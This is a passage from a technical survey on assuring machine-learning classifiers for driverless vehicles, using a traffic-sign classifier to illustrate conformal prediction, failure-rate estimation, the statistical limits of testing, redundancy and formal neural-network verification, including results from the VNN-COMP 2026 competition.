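The number of images limits how small α can be. With 999 images, the smallest useful α is 0.1%, which sets the threshold at the largest score. A smaller α would require a position beyond the end of the ranking, so the list would have to include all 43 classes. If the classifier is right more than 95% of the time, a 95% threshold can exclude every class for some images, leaving their lists empty. Those lists count towards the permitted 5% of misses.

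Lists from two classifiers can also be combined by keeping only the classes that appear in both. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) shows that if the two lists have permitted error rates of α₁ and α₂, the combined list omits the right class with a probability of at most α₁ + α₂. Two lists at 2.5% each therefore give one list at 5%, which may be shorter than either.

### The guarantee is an average

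The 95% is an average over all the images the classifier receives, and some classes can do much worse. Suppose 2% of the signs on a route are stop signs. If the list contains the right class for 96% of the other signs but only 46% of the stop signs, the overall rate is:

0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 46% = 95%

The guarantee holds even though the system misses more than half of the stop signs. The same can happen in snow, at night or in any other condition that is rare in the calibration data.

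One remedy is class-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction, which calculates a separate threshold for each class. This gives a guarantee for stop signs specifically, but each class needs enough images of its own. A permitted error rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 images for each of the 43 classes, or 42,957 in total, which is more than the GTSRB training set contains.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a carmaker has only one. With 999 independent calibration images, there is a 5% chance that the resulting threshold covers less than about 93.8% of future cases. With 99 images, the 93.8% drops to about 91%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the coverage of a single conformal predictor. In a safety case, this guarantee is more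 useful than the average because the assessor has to judge the specific threshold used in the car.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. The wrapper gave more reliable estimates of whether a single answer was right, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For lists of classes, a combination of the two was best at adapting to the difficulty of the image and at keeping the rate steady across conditions. The researchers belong to the institute that develops the wrapper, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

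### Libraries for conformal prediction

TorchCP, MAPIE and PUNCC are open Python libraries that implement conformal prediction. In TorchCP, an engineer chooses a nonconformity score and an error rate, passes in the labelled images to set the threshold, and then requests lists for new images, all in about three lines of code. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TorchCP*, compare it with other libraries, including crepes and Fortuna:

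| Library | Runs on graphics processors | Supports online updating | Built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchCP | yes | yes | PyTorch |
| MAPIE | no | no | NumPy |
| PUNCC | no | no | NumPy |
| crepes | no | yes | NumPy |
| Fortuna | yes | no | JAX |

TorchCP also offers the widest choice of methods in this comparison, with 17 nonconformity scores and 10 ways to calculate thresholds, including class-conditional ones. One alternative score, APS, adds up the softmax scores from the highest-scoring class down to the correct one. In the speed limit example, if the correct class were 60 km/h, its APS score would be 0.62 + 0.30 = 0.92. Lists based on APS tend to adapt better to difficult images but are often longer.

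Huang and colleagues report that TorchCP needs up to 90% less time than MAPIE and PUNCC on large datasets. The speed helps a team that tests many settings on ImageNet, but it hardly matters in a car, where comparing 43 numbers with a threshold takes almost no time in any library. The comparison comes from TorchCP's developers, and other libraries may have added features since, so a team should check the current versions.

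### When the road differs from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the calibration images resemble those the car will see. Conformal prediction needs exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image would be equally likely to occur in any order. Images picked at random from one large collection satisfy this, but images from a car do not, because successive frames show the same sign and the car drives in winter after the data was collected in summer.

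Suppose the list contains the right class for 98% of signs in ordinary weather but only 68% in snow. If 10% of the calibration images show snow, the average is 95%. In a winter week when half the images show snow, it falls to 83%, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed.

If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for the change by weighting the calibration images. Snow is five times as common as in the calibration data, so each snowy image gets a weight of 5, while the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold is then a weighted quantile, and the average returns to 95%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (the 2026 paper) notes that this guarantee requires the ratio between the two distributions to be known. Park and colleagues suggest similar weights for their bins and point out that engineers who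 estimate the weights from unlabelled images also have to allow for the error in the estimate. Weighting cannot help if the calibration data contain no snow.

Some groupings make weights unnecessary. If a wrapper has a separate leaf for snow, that leaf's bound stays valid however often it snows, as long as the snowy images are similar to those in calibration. Likewise, class-conditional thresholds remain valid if stop signs become more common. Neither grouping helps against a change it doesn't account for, such as a new camera.

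Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a theorem that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between calibration and test data, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration cases. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. In the winter example it is 0.4, because the share of snow rises from 10% to 50%. This lowers the guarantee from 95% to about 55%, far below the actual coverage of 83%.

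The theoretical minimum was similarly pessimistic in the paper's experiment. A model calibrated on school mathematics with a target of 88% stayed well above it even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But a minimum of 55% is of little use for a car, and the distance is very hard to measure for real camera images.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) set the threshold using unlabelled images from the new conditions, which the classifier labels itself. When the classifier is uncertain, they partly randomise these labels so that its mistakes do not make the threshold too strict. On three standard image collections, the method reduced the loss of coverage but produced longer lists. The guarantee depends on a limit on how far the images of each class have changed, which the team would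 have to justify separately.

Labels from the new conditions are stronger evidence. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses them to check and adjust an existing classifier when nobody knows how the data have changed. In the simplest case, a carmaker could label 999 independent winter images and calculate a new threshold from them, which would restore the 95% guarantee for similar winter images. It would have to repeat this for each new condition.

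Online methods adjust the permitted error rate after each outcome. In adaptive conformal inference with a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, every miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.95 percentage points and every success raises it by 0.05. The long-run share of misses then stays close to 5% even if the data change. But the car would have to find out soon afterwards whether it had read each sign correctly, for instance from an up-to-date map. Several misses can also occur in a row before the lists become long enough.

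## Estimating the failure rate in use

A bound on one classification helps determine whether a car should act on it. An assessor also needs to know the classifier's overall failure rate, which is the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from its intended use.

Test accuracy gives the failure rate only if the test images contain the same mix of conditions as the road. Suppose the sign classifier misreads 0.2% of signs by day and 3% at night. For a family car that meets 90% of its signs by day, the failure rate is:

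0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%

For a delivery van that meets only 60% of its signs by day, it is:

0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.32%

The same classifier fails almost three times as often in the van as in the other vehicle. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give an error rate of 1.6%, which doesn't match the failure rate in either vehicle.

These mixes are simple examples of an operational profile, the probabilities with which the different kinds of input occur in use.

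### Re-weighting test results

O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, turned the day-and-night calculation into a general method for predicting how a network will perform under conditions other than those of its tests. They divide the possible situations into regions, measure how often the network succeeds in each, and weight the results by the operational profile:

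ML Dependability ≈ sum over regions of P(region in use) × successes in region / tests in region

ML Dependability is the probability that the network completes its task without causing harm. Task Undependability is the probability of a harmless failure, such as confusing two parking signs, and Harmful Undependability is the probability of causing harm. The three probabilities are calculated in the same way and add up to 1.

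An engineer can apply a new profile to old test results. For example, if a car's network was tested in Palo Alto but will operate in Seattle, the engineer can get the new probabilities from weather records.

Instead of a classifier, the experiment tested a small network that moved a simulated robot towards a goal up to 50 inches away while an obstacle crossed its path. Three numbers described each situation: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. Across 100,000 situations spread evenly over the possible values, the network succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%.

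The team divided each of the three ranges into ten, which gave 1,000 regions with about 100 tests each. They then predicted the results for four new mixes of situations, one of which contained only goals beyond 30 inches, where all the collisions had occurred. To check the predictions, they ran 100,000 simulations of each mix. Every prediction was within 2 percentage points of the observed result.

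That is a good result for a success rate near 90%, but an error of 2 points is 200 times a failure rate of 0.01%. The method also assumes that the engineer knows both profiles and that the listed variables fully determine the outcome. The second assumption fails for camera images, because two photographs of a rainy night can differ in many ways that the variables don't capture. O'Brien and colleagues leave perception, and confidence intervals for their predictions, to future work.

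### The Siemens challenge and cell-based models

Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company, challenged students to build a classifier and estimate its misclassification probability as accurately as possible, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, a catalogue page for the code of one entry. The inputs were only points in a square. If they stood for traffic lights, labelling a red point as green would be dangerous, while the opposite mistake would only cause a delay.

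The entry came from RWTH Aachen University. Its training method discouraged dangerous mistakes, and the classifier chose the safer answer whenever its certainty fell below a threshold. The claimed misclassification rates for the three datasets are at most 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45%, limits described as "reliable (though not guaranteed)". They come from indicators of the quality of the training data and, unlike statistical bounds, have no stated confidence level.

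Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, used the challenge as the running example for a more systematic model. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct class. In the example, the closest points of different classes were 0.004013 apart, so cells with sides of 0.004 were small enough. This gave a grid of 250 × 250 cells.
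2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that an input in use falls into cell i. Kernel density estimation does this by spreading the weight of each data point smoothly over its surroundings.
3. Classify random points from each cell and record the error rate λᵢ. (A formal proof that the answer stays the same throughout part of a cell can replace some of this sampling.)
4. Add up the results: failure rate = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + …, with an upper bound calculated from the uncertainty of each estimate.

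Step 3 requires the correct class of each cell. If the labelled data points in a cell all have the same class, that class is the correct one. If they have different classes, the model sets the cell's error rate to 100%, the worst case. If the cell is empty, the classifier's most frequent answer there counts as correct.

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the Siemens example, two other sets of points and two image collections:

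| Data | Test error | Average error over cells | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, the estimated failure rate was 0.4891%, with an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. The estimate is higher than the average over cells because errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

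This precision is misleading. The model assumes that the data represent actual use. If the test points come from the same source, the test error of 1.80% directly estimates the same failure rate, and it is almost four times the upper bound. A likely cause is the treatment of empty cells, because a cell that the classifier gets entirely wrong counts as free of errors. The gap between test error and estimate was largest for the sparse points and smallest for the dense ones, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues still consider their estimate more trustworthy than test accuracy because it uses many more test cases and weights them by the operational profile.

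For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the team used another network to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They then examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the published speeds of 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, processing the cells one at a time would take about 20 and 43 hours. The team gives no upper bounds for the images.

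The estimates for images are higher than the test error because small changes to the pixels often caused mistakes. It is uncertain whether a real camera produces such changes. The model assumes that all inputs within a small region are equally likely, and an engineer would have to justify this assumption for each application.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) improves the version for images by testing a random sample of small regions, instead of only the most probable ones, and weighting each result by the region's estimated probability. This makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, but the calculation ignores errors in the estimated operational profile. That profile is probably the hardest part to get right for camera images.

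### Choosing which images to label

A fleet of cars can record millions of images in use, so there is no need to model the operational profile separately, but somebody has to label the images. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares ways to estimate a network's accuracy from only 50 to 800 labels.

In simple random sampling, testers label randomly chosen images and count the classifier's errors. If the failure rate is 0.48%, a sample of 200 images contains about one error on average.

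Other techniques use information that is available without labels, such as the softmax score. Let an image's doubt be 1 minus its highest score. Simple unequal probability sampling (SUPS) selects images in proportion to their doubt, so it finds more errors, and then corrects for having looked in the worst places:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over the errors of (average doubt / doubt of the image)

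Suppose the average doubt is 0.05. An image with a score of 0.60 has a doubt of 0.40, so it is eight times as likely to enter the sample as an image with average doubt, and misclassifying it counts as one-eighth of an error. An image with a score of 0.999 has a doubt of 0.001, so misclassifying it counts as 50 errors. In a sample of 200, that would raise the estimated failure rate by 25 percentage points. Such images rarely enter the sample, so the estimate is right on average, but an individual estimate can be far off.

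Stratified sampling, a less extreme method, sorts the images into ten groups by how uncertain their classifications are. It takes more images from groups that are large or whose uncertainty varies widely, and weights each group's error rate by the group's size. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), by the same researchers, introduced DeepEST, which combines random selection with a search for images whose classifications are uncertain.

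Guerriero and colleagues tested eight techniques on nine classifiers and two steering networks, with 30 repetitions of each combination. With 200 labels and the softmax score as a guide, four of the techniques found these average numbers of misclassified images:

| Technique | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
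| SUPS | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Techniques that found more errors did not necessarily estimate their frequency better. Most techniques estimated accuracy about equally well, and DeepEST was one of the two that did worse. Stratified sampling ranked among the three most precise techniques in 22 of 24 comparisons, while simple random sampling, which needs no extra information, did so in 12. A carmaker that only wants the failure rate could therefore use stratified sampling, but SUPS is a better choice if it also wants misclassified images for retraining.

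These classifiers misclassified 5% to 43% of images, far more than a safety-critical system could tolerate. If a classifier fails once in 10,000 images, a random sample of 800 labelled images would contain 0.08 misclassified images on average. Even if SUPS found five times as many, as it roughly did on MNIST, most samples would contain none.

### Tests without labels

An automated oracle is a program that checks whether an answer is right when the input has no label. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, Guerriero (2020) built one from three kinds of rules. Some express knowledge about the task, for example that a car must not move while its proximity alarm is on. Some come from patterns in the training data, and others from patterns in the network's output when it makes mistakes. An answer that breaks a rule counts as a failure.

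He tried the oracle on an MNIST classifier, using 20,000 tests in each of five repetitions. For comparison, he ran two more networks and treated the majority answer of the three as correct.

The rules gave an average accuracy of 92.3%, when the true figure was 96.1%, so their estimate of the failure rate was almost twice the true rate. The majority vote gave 98.6%, against a true figure of 96.0%, so it missed more than half of the failures. This is probably because networks trained for the same task make the same mistakes on the same images.

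For a safety case, it is better to overestimate the failure rate than to underestimate it. But five repetitions on one collection of digits are not enough to show that the rules will never underestimate it. Some of the rules also relied on knowing whether the digit was in the lower or upper half of the range, which is part of the answer. The sign classifier would need a comparable source of information, such as a map.

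### The limit of testing

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes limits from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The probability of failure per demand must not exceed 0.1 at the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, and 0.0001 at the highest, SIL 4. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an encounter with a sign.

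The bound for error-free tests gives the number of independent tests that a claim requires. At 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ requires 29,956 tests without a failure, and demonstrating 10⁻⁷ requires 29,957,322. If one test fails, the totals rise to about 47,400 and 47.4 million. Retraining produces a new classifier, so engineers have to start the tests again.

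The smaller claim is feasible but demanding. The GTSRB training images show only 1,307 physical signs, and a team would need about 23 times as many different signs. To test a failure rate of 10⁻⁷, a car that passed a new sign every minute would have to drive day and night for 57 years. A large fleet could collect the images much sooner, but labelling errors would be a problem because people mislabel 1.16% of the GTSRB test images, which is more than 100,000 times the failure rate being tested.

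A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per classification is a reasonable goal. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day and pass a sign every minute, at that rate they would still misread an average of six signs a day.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates in a feasible time. For example, aircraft designers aim for catastrophic failure rates of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after n tests without failure the chance of passing another n is only about 50%.

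### Adding prior evidence

Assessors usually have evidence besides test results. Bayesian inference combines the results with a prior, which is the probability the assessor gave each possible failure rate before the tests. Few assessors can justify a complete prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of the prior, such as 90% confidence that the classifier meets its design target. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with this statement.

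Let a be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design target t. After n tests without failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the failure rate is no higher than a less strict limit b:

confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula assumes that a good classifier barely meets its target and a bad one is barely worse than b, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

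Suppose the assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than one-tenth of the rate to be demonstrated. Reaching 95% confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ then takes about 8,300 failure-free tests instead of 30,000, and for 10⁻⁷ it takes 8.3 million instead of 30 million. This saves almost three-quarters of the tests, but 8.3 million is still a huge number, and the assessor would have to justify 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁸ before testing began. Zhao and colleagues offer their cell model as a source of such prior knowledge, although its result for the Siemens example suggests that it can be too optimistic.

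Salako and Muhammad focused mainly on what happens after a failure. They considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes. Assessors then need roughly 10¹⁰ further successes to regain 95% confidence if they know only that a failure occurred, but about 10¹³ if they also know which type it was.

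Even this recovery requires evidence that both types of failure have some minimum probability. Without that evidence, an assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never raise a false alarm. One false alarm then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. Ignoring the type of failure therefore made the assessment look better, even though the calculation was supposed to be conservative.

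The tests also have to be independent. Salako and Muhammad modelled assessors who had some doubt that they were, and found that the assessors' guaranteed confidence at first rose with the number of failure-free tests but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, if a carmaker's classifier reads ten million signs correctly during one dry summer, that is weak evidence of how it will perform in winter.

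### Redundancy and simple checks

Engineers can also design the system so that a single misclassification does not cause an accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a detector for driverless freight trains with two separate channels. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both miss an obstacle is the product of their individual probabilities of missing it.

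This greatly reduces the number of tests. Two channels that each fail at a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁷. Each channel would need only about 11,700 failure-free tests to bound its failure rate with 97.5% confidence, so that both bounds hold with at least 95% confidence.

However, bad weather can corrupt the images for both channels at once, and the study identifies this as the remaining common cause of failure. Suppose each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 in clear weather and 2% in snow, and 1% of obstacles appear in snow. Each channel's overall failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying the two gives 9 × 10⁻⁸. But even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather, the actual rate is:

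0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.02² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 45 times the product of the overall rates, and almost all of it comes from snow. A second sensor that works differently, such as radar, would probably help more than a second camera.

Another option, described in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, is to add a simple program that checks every dangerous decision the network makes and blocks harmful reactions. Only the program then has to meet the required safety integrity level. For the sign classifier, the program could prevent the car from accelerating beyond the speed limit on a map. It is harder to find an equally simple check for a missed stop sign, especially if the map is out of date.

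O'Brien and colleagues tried a similar idea with their robot. All the collisions had occurred with goals at least 38.47 inches away, so they added a rule that kept the network's goals within 37.97 inches. In 100,000 new simulations, collisions fell from 5.47% to 0.007%. The success rate also rose unexpectedly, from 90.35% to 95.19%, because the network more often waited for the obstacle to pass. The seven remaining collisions give a 95% upper bound of 0.013% on the collision rate, so even 100,000 simulations would not quite support a claimed rate of 10⁻⁴.

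## Formal proof of properties

Testing can only try some of a classifier's possible inputs. Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a stated region. For the sign classifier, the region could contain all slightly altered versions of one photograph of a stop sign, and the requirement could be that the classifier labels them all as stop signs.

Even a region this small contains too many images to test exhaustively. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels consists of 2,700 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the region contains 3²⁷⁰⁰ images, a number with 1,289 digits.

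### What a verifier has to prove

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. It looks for an input that satisfies the first condition but produces an output that violates the second. It either proves that no such input exists, finds one (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it for one image x with correct class k and a limit ε on the size of the changes. If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the property is:

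for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: yₖ(x′) > yⱼ(x′) for every other class j

Here y stands for the logits. The verifier can ignore softmax because it doesn't change their order. For a stop sign in GTSRB, the verifier has to prove 42 inequalities, one for each other class. This property covers all alterations up to the limit, whereas perturbation loss depends on a few chosen ones.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true.

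### A network that must never choose an empty slot

nn-dependability-kit includes a verifier, which Cheng and colleagues demonstrate on part of an adaptive cruise control system. One module finds vehicles in the camera image and draws a box around each, and another finds the edges of the lane. A network then receives up to ten boxes and the lane data, and chooses the vehicle that the car should follow or reports that there is none.

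If the camera image shows eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty. Choosing one of them would make the car follow a vehicle that does not exist. An engineer gives the verifier these conditions:

- input: slots 9 and 10 are empty, and all other inputs lie between their smallest and largest possible values
- forbidden output: slot 9 or slot 10 has the highest score

If no input satisfies both, the network cannot make this mistake for any arrangement of the other eight vehicles, recorded or not. The engineer would have to repeat the proof for other numbers of vehicles. Cheng and colleagues describe the check but do not report its outcome.

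The property is easy to write down because the inputs are coordinates and an empty slot has a fixed code. It is also quite narrow, since the network could satisfy it and still follow the wrong one of the eight vehicles. The proof does not cover mistakes by the module that detects the vehicles.

### Bounding a small network

A small network with two inputs shows how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

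Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. This is true because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and so does x₂ − x₁
2. after ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1
3. the sum therefore lies between 0 and 2

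The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, as if both could be 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

Interval arithmetic is an example of abstract interpretation, which calculates with a simple shape that encloses all possible values instead of with the values themselves. Intervals give a box, while more elaborate shapes keep some of the relations between values. nn-dependability-kit also offers octagons, which can store limits on the sum or difference of two values, such as "the two neurons add up to at most 1". Other tools use zonotopes, which describe many values as combinations of the same few unknowns.

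A second way to tighten the bound is linear relaxation, which encloses the bent ReLU function between straight lines. If the input d of a neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then:

ReLU(d) ≤ u(d − l) / (u − l)

In the example, d = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The first neuron is therefore at most (d + 1)/2 and the second at most (−d + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Relaxation succeeds here because it propagates formulas instead of numbers.

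In a deep network, the gaps between the straight lines and the ReLU functions accumulate from layer to layer. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) shows that the error at the output can grow exponentially with the error at each neuron. Tighter lines in the early layers therefore help a lot, but are often not enough.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. In the example, it can split on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

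- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off and the first lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron is off and the second lies between 0 and 1, so again y ≤ 1.

Even plain intervals now prove the property, because each neuron is either fully on or fully off in each case and no longer needs an approximation. Branch and bound repeatedly calculates bounds, sets aside the cases where they prove the property, and splits the rest.

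The proof is difficult because n neurons that could be on or off produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Wang and colleagues observe that only a small share of neurons can switch within a typical region. Their tool, Neurify, splits first on the neurons with the most influence on the output. When the relaxed problem yields a possible counterexample, Neurify runs it through the real network, since the approximation may have produced a false one.

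A verifier can also split the range of an input, for example into x₁ below and above 0.5. This works well for networks with a few inputs but not for networks that take images with thousands of pixel values. Neurify, using relaxation and splitting on neurons, could check networks ten times as large as earlier tools could and was on average 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex, a verifier from the previous year.

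### The main tools

Three of the best-known early tools come from ETH Zürich, and only the first is mainly a verifier:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| ERAN | Proves properties by abstract interpretation, with exact solvers as an option |
| DiffAI | Uses such bounds during training, so that the finished network is easier to prove robust |
| DL2 | Turns logical rules into a training loss and searches for inputs that satisfy or break a rule, but gives no proof |
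| Marabou | Successor to Reluplex; solves linear constraints and splits on whether neurons are on or off |
| α,β-CROWN | Combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors |
| NNV | Calculates the set of reachable outputs layer by layer with star sets, a flexible shape related to zonotopes |
| PyRAT | Uses several kinds of zonotope, and branch and bound on inputs or neurons |

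α,β-CROWN takes its name from two sets of adjustable numbers. The lower line for a neuron that may be on or off can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound on the final output. The β values bring the conditions from each split into the same calculation.

### The 2026 competition

Developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on thirteen tools. The main track contained 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

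| Tool | Tasks solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Answers judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Neither ERAN nor Marabou entered in either year.

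SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits into cases, so its results show how much splitting contributes. The ACAS Xu tasks use small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Of their 186 properties, 139 are true. SuperSimple proved 54 of these, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139 within the limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first checked these properties, a single proof could take days.

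Small sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs raised the overall figure to 94%. They made up almost a third of the tasks, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them, compared with 91% of the rest. The developers also chose their tools' settings, so an engineer with a new network might get worse results.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter network, though some of them allow changes to only one pixel. But on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 robustness properties. That set excludes images that were easy to prove or easy to attack.

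### Traffic signs in the competition

One set of 45 tasks used three GTSRB classifiers. These were binarised networks, which restrict most or all of their weights to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. For each classifier, the designers picked three test images and five limits on the change to each pixel value (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15). If pixel values are on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the largest limit is about 6% of the range.

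No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine remained undecided. A counterexample within a limit of 3 is also within the limits of 5, 10 and 15, so the undecided ones are probably those with the smallest limits. Two of the three classifiers had a test accuracy above 95%.

These counterexamples are useful evidence against those classifiers, since each is an altered image that an engineer can inspect. They are weaker evidence about traffic-sign classifiers in general, because binarised networks are unusual, only three of the thirteen tools solved any of these tasks, and nine combinations of image and classifier are a very small sample.

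### What share of a region is safe?

Ordinary verification gives the same negative answer whether a property fails for one input in the region or for half of them. Preimage methods estimate the share of the region for which the property holds. The preimage of an output condition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it.

Suppose the engineer of the small network wants y to be at most 0.5. This condition fails at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = 1. Within the unit square of possible inputs, it fails in two corner triangles with an area of 0.125 each, so it holds for 75% of the square.

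A preimage method finds this share in steps. For the whole square, relaxation gives only y ≤ 1, which does not identify any safe inputs. The method then splits the square by the sign of x₁ − x₂, which makes the formula for y exact in each half. All inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 are safe in one half, and all inputs with x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.5 are safe in the other, which together make up the full 75%.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to convolutional image classifiers with a tool called PREMAP2. One application is a traffic sign partly covered by a sticker or a sunbeam. The region contains every possible combination of colours within a square patch, while the rest of the image stays fixed. Within the time limit, PREMAP2 finished three times as many non-trivial patch tasks as its predecessor. On control tasks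 with fewer inputs, it was at least ten times as fast.

PREMAP2 guarantees the property for every input in the part it marks as safe, but it estimates the size of that part by random sampling. An engineer who wants only the overall share of safe inputs could sample patches at random, run the classifier and calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound. This would take much less computation but, unlike PREMAP2, would not identify which inputs are safe.

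The share of inputs that are safe depends on how likely each input is. Most random combinations of colours look more like static on a screen than a sticker, so a safe share of 99% could still exclude most real stickers. PREMAP2 accepts unequal probabilities for the inputs, which helps if they are known. For deliberate attacks, the worst case matters more than the share, because an attacker will look for inputs in the remaining 1%.

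### Small regions and unwritten properties

A proof of local robustness covers only images close to one given image. In use, a car's camera almost never takes an image that is within a few intensity levels of a test image in every pixel. Engineers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Like ordinary accuracy, this is a statistical estimate that depends on representative test data.

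One set of competition tasks came from networks whose training had specifically aimed at provable robustness. Its designer checked all 10,000 test images for each network. Four of the six networks classify CIFAR-10 images, two of them in a standard width and two in a wider version. The standard ones had these results:

| Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
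| 2/255 (0.8%) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 (3.1%) | 57.2% | 35.5% |

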